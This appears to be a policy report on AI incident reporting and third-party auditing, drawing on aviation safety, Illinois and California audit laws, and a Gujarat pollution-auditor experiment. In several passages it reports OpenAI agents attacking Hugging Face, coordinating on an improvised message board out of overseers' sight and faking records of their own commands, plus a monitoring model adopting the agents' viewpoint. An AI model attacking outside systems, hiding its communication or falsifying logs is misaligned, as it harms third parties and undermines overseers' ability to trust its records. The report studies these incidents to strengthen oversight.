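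In February 2024, an expert panel required by the 2020 law reported that Boeing had reorganised its certification unit in a way that gave managers fewer opportunities to interfere. More than three years after the reform, however, managers could still retaliate, for example through decisions about pay, so some of the pressure revealed by the 2016 survey was still possible. The panel also found a disconnect between senior management and other staff on safety culture.

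### Reports that go to NASA

The Aviation Safety Reporting System collects reports from pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers. The FAA relies on it for safety information but has NASA run it. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, call it the gold standard of voluntary reporting. They explain that NASA does not regulate airlines, so people trust it more with reports of their own mistakes. A regulator may also be reluctant to ask for reports that could make its own work look bad. The National Security Agency would have the same reason for reluctance if it collected reports of harm from AI models it had judged to be below its threshold.

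NASA removes names and other identifying details from each report before sharing it. The FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or licence suspension if the violation was inadvertent and the person reported it to NASA within ten days and has had no other recent violations. A pilot who accidentally flies at the wrong altitude therefore has a good reason to report it.

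The FAA also involved the industry early in designing the system, which helped win its support. By 2023, NASA had received over two million reports. It regularly sends out information about hazards, some of which is available nowhere else.

Most of this information comes from events in which nobody was hurt. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Another estimate suggests that near misses can occur up to 300 times as often as harmful events. Near misses let people learn how a failure starts without waiting for someone to die, and they can also reveal what prevented the harm. The Lion Air flight on the day before the first crash was a near miss. Its captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches that had saved the aircraft, so the next crew lacked an important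 clue.

### Why voluntary reports can't give a rate

Like the road safety regulator, NASA can't use the number of reports to work out how often something goes wrong. In a voluntary system, that number also depends on how willing people are to report. Their willingness can change if, for example, an airline reminds its pilots that reporting protects them.

The promise of immunity also affects which events pilots report. A pilot benefits most from it when the FAA is likely to find out anyway, for instance because an air traffic controller noticed the error. Pilots have less reason to report mistakes that nobody else could have seen, although these may be just as dangerous. Dividing the number of reports by the number of flights wouldn't remove this bias.

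This matters little for the system's main purpose. A few good descriptions of a confusing warning light can be enough to justify fixing it. But to tell whether the fix made flying safer, officials need information that doesn't depend on people choosing to report, such as data from the aircraft.

### What nine reporting systems suggest for AI

Wei and Heim compared incident reporting in nine American fields: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They found that few systems both help people learn from mistakes and hold companies responsible, because people report less if they expect a fine. A government that wants both may need separate systems. Regulators usually run mandatory systems, which mostly cover serious harm, while voluntary systems can collect near misses and smaller problems.

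Aviation's success with confidential reporting is hard to copy. The railway regulator set up a similar system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective. Confidentiality and a neutral operator were evidently not enough to persuade most railway companies to join.

Companies can also exploit a definition. Some state laws on data breaches exempted encrypted data, and companies then left breaches unreported even when the thieves had also taken the key. States that closed this loophole had 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches, which suggests that the wording affected how well companies protected data as well as how much they reported. In US cybersecurity more broadly, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap, making the results difficult to combine.

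Wei and Heim doubt that the AI industry can adopt the aviation model unchanged. AI developers compete intensely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes rely on labour unions, which barely exist in the AI industry. A general-purpose model can also cause harm in many sectors, so the people who notice a problem may have no connection with the developer. Wei and Heim suggest several channels for different groups, as the United States has for pesticides, where farm workers, doctors, poison control centres and state governments all contribute information. They did not compare the costs and benefits of incident reporting with those of other policies, so their study is more useful for designing a reporting system than for deciding whether to build one.

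*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, recommends a similar division for AI. Companies would at first have to report only a narrow set of severe events, and voluntary reports would cover the rest. The paper argues that a broad or vague duty could discourage participation or overwhelm the system with poor reports. But California already has a narrow duty, and according to state officials it did not cover the Hugging Face breach. The road safety regulator started with a broad duty instead, and dropped minor crashes once it knew that they taught it little. If a government starts with a narrow duty, it needs a voluntary channel that people use, or it won't find out what the duty misses.

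A confidential reporting channel like NASA's might have helped inside OpenAI, where some staff knew by late June 2026 that agents were using an improvised message board. They could have described this to a neutral body without accusing a colleague or deciding whether it met a legal definition. But the body would have needed a way to warn OpenAI's leaders quickly. Removing details that identify the person reporting would also be harder than in aviation, because only a handful of people may know about an experiment on an unreleased model.

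### Where aviation differs

Aircraft designs change slowly. The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967, and the MAX was its twelfth derivative. A lesson from one flight may therefore stay useful for decades on thousands of similar aircraft. AI developers may replace a model within months, so a report about one model may be out of date before anybody analyses it. But slow change can also be dangerous, because the FAA can assess a new version of an old design mainly by looking at the parts that changed. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that this process did not adequately consider how all the parts worked together.

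Aviation authorities also share many standards. Specialists from nine foreign authorities could examine the FAA's work because they used similar rules and methods at home. Wei and Heim found no agreed definition of an incident in their survey of AI, and researchers had not settled on common methods of investigation. Reviewers from several countries would first have to agree on what an AI developer should have done.

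The biggest difference between aviation and AI is probably who investigates. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examines serious accidents but has no power to regulate. It is insulated from political pressure and lets outside experts take part, including companies, which have a reason to cooperate because taking part gives them access to information about the accident. Indonesia's transport safety committee investigated the Lion Air crash and published its final report within a year. Neither Boeing nor the FAA could decide which questions the committee would ask. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI chose to invite investigators and set the limits of their inquiry.

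## Outside auditors and embedded evaluators

From 2028, Illinois will require the largest frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year. It is the first US state to do so, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The governor signed the law on 6 July 2026, two weeks before OpenAI discovered that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. In September, California passed two laws on AI auditors, and Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. The White House Accord also includes a promise to work with independent auditors. These auditors and evaluators could narrow the information gap without governments having to hire many more specialists.

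### Who hires the auditor and who reads the report

The Illinois audit applies to frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the rules, describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. That assessment includes whether the developer has put senior staff in charge and given them enough authority. Carlucci and colleagues, who had only public documents, often couldn't tell who was in charge of a safety task, so an audit would add information that public documents often lack.

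The audit covers only one section of the Act, although Levi and colleagues describe it as a check on the developer's obligations under the Act. That section covers the safety framework, reports on new models, summaries of risks from internal use and the truth of the developer's safety statements. The duty to report critical safety incidents is in a different section, so an auditor wouldn't have to check whether the developer reported each one to the state. The auditor might still examine how the developer handles incidents, because the framework must describe this.

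The developer also writes the framework that the auditor checks it against. Illinois requires the framework to cover internal use, but the developer decides how much to promise. If it promised to monitor "most" internal use, an auditor could correctly report full compliance even if nobody monitored the most dangerous tests. OpenAI had this kind of gap in July.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of published documents. To protect its secrets, the developer may insist that the auditor read the materials on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The law doesn't mention interviews with staff, so an auditor may have to negotiate for them.

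The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and to send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. If officials ask for the report, the law entitles them only to a redacted version, so the auditor may know much more than the state does.

California has passed a law to regulate AI auditors, but the law states that no company has to hire one. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the law a "first-in-the-nation framework" for independent assessments. Each designated organisation must report yearly to the agency and the legislature on its methods, governance and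 funding, but not on what it found at any developer, so the state may not learn how the models performed.

The other law deals with misconduct by auditors. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone who sells or conducts certain AI audits from 2029 will have to register with a state agency. The public can report misconduct to the agency, which can investigate auditors and remove them from the registry. This would help if California later required audits, because officials would already have a list of auditors and a way to discipline them.

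| Design | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Access | Who receives the findings | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois: yearly audits from 2028 | The developer | The developer | All materials reasonably necessary | The developer; the state and the public get a redacted copy | The Attorney General can sue over a violation |
| California SB 813: designated verifiers | Any company that wants an assessment | Usually the assessed company | Whatever the company agrees to | The company, under its contract | No set consequence |
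| California AB 1405: registered auditors from 2029 | Whoever orders the audit | Usually whoever orders the audit | Whatever the parties agree, unless another law sets terms | The audited company | No set consequence for the company; the state can remove a dishonest auditor from the registry |
| Federal research centres (a proposal) | The Defense Department | The federal government | Models that developers submit voluntarily | Federal agencies | Agencies decide whether the model meets the threshold, but can't block its release |

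The proposal in the last row comes from the Federation of American Scientists, which wants federally funded research centres to assess models under Trump's executive order. Its candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The centres' contracts with the government restrict outside work, so they don't rely on money from developers. They already have secure buildings and cleared staff, which should limit the extra cost and delay.

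But these centres are less independent of the government. They already work for the agencies that run the classified test, and the Defense Department would choose the assessors. A centre might readily tell the National Security Agency that a developer's model is dangerous, but hesitate to say that the agency's own threshold is wrong. This is a weakness because the proposal is meant to catch the agency's errors.

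Embedded evaluators would work inside a company on a continuing basis. Perez (2026) reports in *The Law of Stop* that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed them on 12 September, along with coordinated checkpoints for AI capabilities. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the proposal the same day, and Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the evaluators. Because the promise is voluntary, each company and its evaluators can agree on the matters covered by the table's columns and change the terms later.

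An embedded evaluator could learn of a problem much sooner than an auditor who comes once a year. An evaluator who had seen the alert that led OpenAI's staff to the agents' message board in June could have questioned their advice to let the test continue. But the government would have learned of the problem only if the evaluator could tell officials without asking OpenAI first.

Daily contact can also make an evaluator less independent. People who share an office with engineers for a year come to depend on their goodwill, and may start to see problems as the company does. On the 737 MAX, Boeing's authorised representatives felt this pressure strongly because Boeing employed them. Outside evaluators would face less pressure, but it could be only slightly less if their next contract depended on the company's approval.

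### From documents to deep access

Two auditors can both report that a company's safeguards are sound, even if one only read the company's policies and the other searched its logs and questioned its staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

At the lower levels, auditors rely more on information the company provides and can mostly comment on a particular system. At the higher levels, they rely less on the company's word and examine the whole company, including its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. The first level matches the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for frontier AI. The second requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements, and the paper sets it as a near-term goal for the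 most advanced developers. The third and fourth aren't yet feasible, but at the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

Suppose a developer claims that it monitors its agents for misconduct during tests. From documents alone, an auditor can conclude that a written policy exists and doesn't contradict the company's other policies. Testing the model shows how it behaves in those tests, but not whether anyone at the company monitors it. With logs and staff interviews, the auditor can check which tests the monitoring covered and what happened after an alert. To reach the fourth level, the auditor would also have to establish that the company hadn't withheld or altered any important logs.

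That last step would be difficult even at an honest company. Some of OpenAI's agents faked records of their own commands, so a developer can unknowingly give an auditor false evidence.

Brundage and colleagues propose giving auditors access to a model's internals, training records, the company's allocation of computing power, governance records and staff. To protect secrets, a company could show some material to only a few auditors on its premises, or have an AI system summarise material too sensitive to share. AI summaries should be treated with caution, because the model used to read the transcripts at OpenAI tended to adopt the agents' point of view.

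Audit findings can also go out of date within days, because developers keep changing their models and software. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the assumptions it depends on and to lapse when these no longer hold. They would combine periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as safety culture, with automated monitoring and a new review after a serious incident or major release. Illinois requires only the yearly audit. If an auditor approved a company's test environment in January and engineers replaced it in February, the outdated report could stay on the company's website until the next audit.

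Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that evaluate or audit AI systems, so they may benefit if governments adopt its advice. But they admit, against that interest, that nobody can yet deliver the two highest levels of their scale. The scale would still be useful to legislators. Illinois requires "generally accepted auditing standards" without stating how deeply an auditor must look, and a minimum level would make the requirement much clearer.

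### The experiment in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) provides good evidence on what happens when auditors stop depending on the companies they check. It reports an experiment that Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, a state in India. Gujarat required certain industrial plants to have an outside auditor measure their pollution every year, and the plants chose and paid the auditors.

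The sample consisted of 473 plants. For two years, the researchers put a randomly selected half of them under different rules:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
3. Independent technical staff returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

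The other plants kept the old system. Their auditors reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot from chimneys), but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, as you would expect if someone had made them up so that the plants would pass.

Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a pollution standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, so lack of skill can't explain the false reports. The plants' emissions also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the usual variation between plants. Most of the reduction came from the heaviest polluters, which had the most to lose from an honest report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

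The researchers changed several rules at once, so they can't show how much each one contributed. But the experiment gives strong evidence that the combined changes worked. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015.

### What carries over to AI

Illinois has chosen a system much like Gujarat's old one. It forbids fees that depend on the audit's result, but an auditor still has a reason to be lenient if it expects a dissatisfied client to hire someone else next year, and Illinois does nothing to prevent that. California's SB 813 has the same weakness.

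Legislators could copy the assignment and payment rules fairly easily. Illinois already charges large developers a share of the cost of running the law, according to Levi and colleagues. The state could fund audits with a similar charge and assign the auditors itself. Brundage and colleagues say that alternatives to payment by the audited company urgently need to be explored. They also want standard terms of engagement so that companies can't shop around for a favourable auditor.

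Repeat measurement is harder to copy. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same chimney and compare the result with a legal limit. There is no agreed measure of how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe, so if two auditors disagreed about that, a regulator couldn't tell which was wrong. For the same reason, a regulator couldn't reward auditors for accuracy, as the Gujarat experiment did in its second year.

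Audits contain many smaller claims that a second team could check, such as whether monitoring was on during a test, how many runs the company searched for incidents, or when a warning reached a manager. If an auditor's report contained 50 factual claims and 5 were false, a second team that checked 10 at random would have about a 69% chance of finding at least one false claim. That would strongly deter an auditor that could lose its licence. But the company would have to preserve the logs, because the model might no longer be in use by the time the second team arrived.

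This would make auditors more careful about facts, but it wouldn't establish that the company is safe. An auditor might even respond by filling the report with easily checked facts and saying less about the risks that matter most. Regulators would still need somebody to review the auditor's judgement.

The other obstacle is the small number of companies. Random assignment among three qualified auditors would still stop a developer from picking the most lenient one, but an experiment on a handful of frontier developers couldn't be expected to give a clear statistical result. It would be more practical to have two auditors examine the same company separately and compare their reports. Connecticut's pilot, which allows up to five verification organisations, could be a good place to try this. If the two reports agreed, officials would have some reason for confidence, although both auditors might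 have missed the same thing by using the same methods.

### Too few auditors, and those who want to join the industry

MultiState, a firm that follows state legislation, notes in *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* that the 2028 start gives the AI safety community about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. That isn't much time, because people who know enough to audit a frontier developer can usually get a job at one. The British institute and the American testing centre also want to hire them.

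The field is small, so staff can move easily between developers and auditors. An early version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version only bars them from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit, so an auditor could write a favourable report and apply to the company as soon as the audit ends.

A reasonable argument for the shorter ban is that excluding auditors for a year from the companies that most want their skills could deter the best candidates from auditing. Brundage and colleagues nevertheless recommend a waiting period in both directions, and would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships. They suggest that auditing organisations form consortia or subcontract parts of the work, since few have experts in all three of AI evaluation, security and corporate governance.

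Accounting firms could supply more staff, and California exempts licensed accountants from some of its registration and independence rules because another state board already regulates them. Accountants know how to trace a claim to a record and document their work. But they would need help judging whether a test of a model was sound, and a well-known firm's signature could give readers more confidence than the technical work deserved.

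Somebody also has to supervise the auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend a body that can revoke an auditor's accreditation, similar to the one that inspects the auditors of companies listed on American stock exchanges. Supervision takes money and expertise too. In 2025, California's agency estimated that running an early version of the auditor registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The upper figure is as much as the federal testing centre's whole budget.

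### One more layer

An auditor adds another step at which information can get lost. Under the Illinois law, an engineer's concern would have to reach the auditor, appear in the report and remain there after the company's redactions before an official could read it. An official who reads that the company "substantially complied" might also look into it less than they would have without the audit.

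However, officials in Illinois have no routine access to a developer's unredacted records, and without the audit, nobody outside the company might ever read them. An auditor may also notice connections that officials would miss, such as a warning in one department that explains a strange result in another. So the audit can give the state more information than it had, even if some of what the auditor learns is lost before it reaches officials.

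Illinois could reduce the loss by having the auditor send the full report directly to the state. The law already exempts any unredacted audit report the state holds from public records requests, which is the main safeguard for trade secrets. Officials would still need secure storage and someone who understood the report. The company would need a chance to correct factual errors, which Brundage and colleagues also recommend, but it could send its corrections alongside the report instead of editing it.

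The law also does not require an auditor to warn the state immediately about an urgent danger, though legislators could add that duty in one sentence. The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would give a verification organisation 72 hours to refer such a danger to the government. An Illinois auditor that discovered a model escaping its test environment might have to choose between keeping its confidentiality agreement and warning the state early.

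### Legal protection for passing an audit

A company is more likely to volunteer for an audit if it gets something in return, such as protection from lawsuits. An early version of SB 813 might have offered developers this protection if a certified model caused harm, according to LegiPlex's bill summary, *California Senate Bill SB813*. But under the law as passed, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, the system's audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case.

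Strong legal protection for audited developers would be risky while audits are mostly shallow. A developer could buy the least demanding audit that qualified, and a victim might then lose in court because of an audit that didn't cover what went wrong. The public would also never see any documents that the lawsuit would have revealed.

Without any protection, though, a company might avoid voluntary audits because a critical report could help somebody sue it. The final wording of SB 813 seems a sensible compromise. A court can give weight to a thorough audit and very little to a superficial one, as long as the judge can tell which it was, and assurance levels would help with that.

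Brundage and colleagues want limited safe harbours for people who audit or research AI systems in good faith and follow established practices. Otherwise an auditor might leave out a well-founded criticism for fear that the company would sue.

### When the auditor finds a problem

In Gujarat, the plants knew that a regulator could punish them if an honest auditor reported heavy pollution. Illinois's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest companies the audit rule covers, which have $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is about 0.2% of that revenue. The leading developers earn far more and would hardly notice the fine. They may worry more about the publicity, because they must post the report on their own websites.

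The law doesn't require a developer to follow the auditor's recommendations, and it gives the state no power to stop a dangerous model. Perez examined forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe and Asia and found that only seven contain binding requirements on stopping a system. He proposes giving supervising authorities and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence needed to justify a stop.

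Buyers and insurers could penalise developers long before a court fined them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits of the AI systems they buy, with stricter requirements for defence and health, and that government suppliers carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. A developer might then lose a large contract over a bad audit. However, a customer who badly wants the best model may overlook the audit, and a developer that earns little from government contracts may not care about losing them.

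An audit could also protect a company from an excessive restriction. In June 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, and the company withdrew both from everyone because it couldn't sort its users by nationality. As Perez recounts, the government cited a demonstrated way to bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, and that other public models had comparable abilities. Full access returned on 1 July, after the company trained a filter to block the method. An outside assessor with access to the models could have tested both sides' claims during those weeks, and might have shown that the restriction was justified or that it could end sooner.
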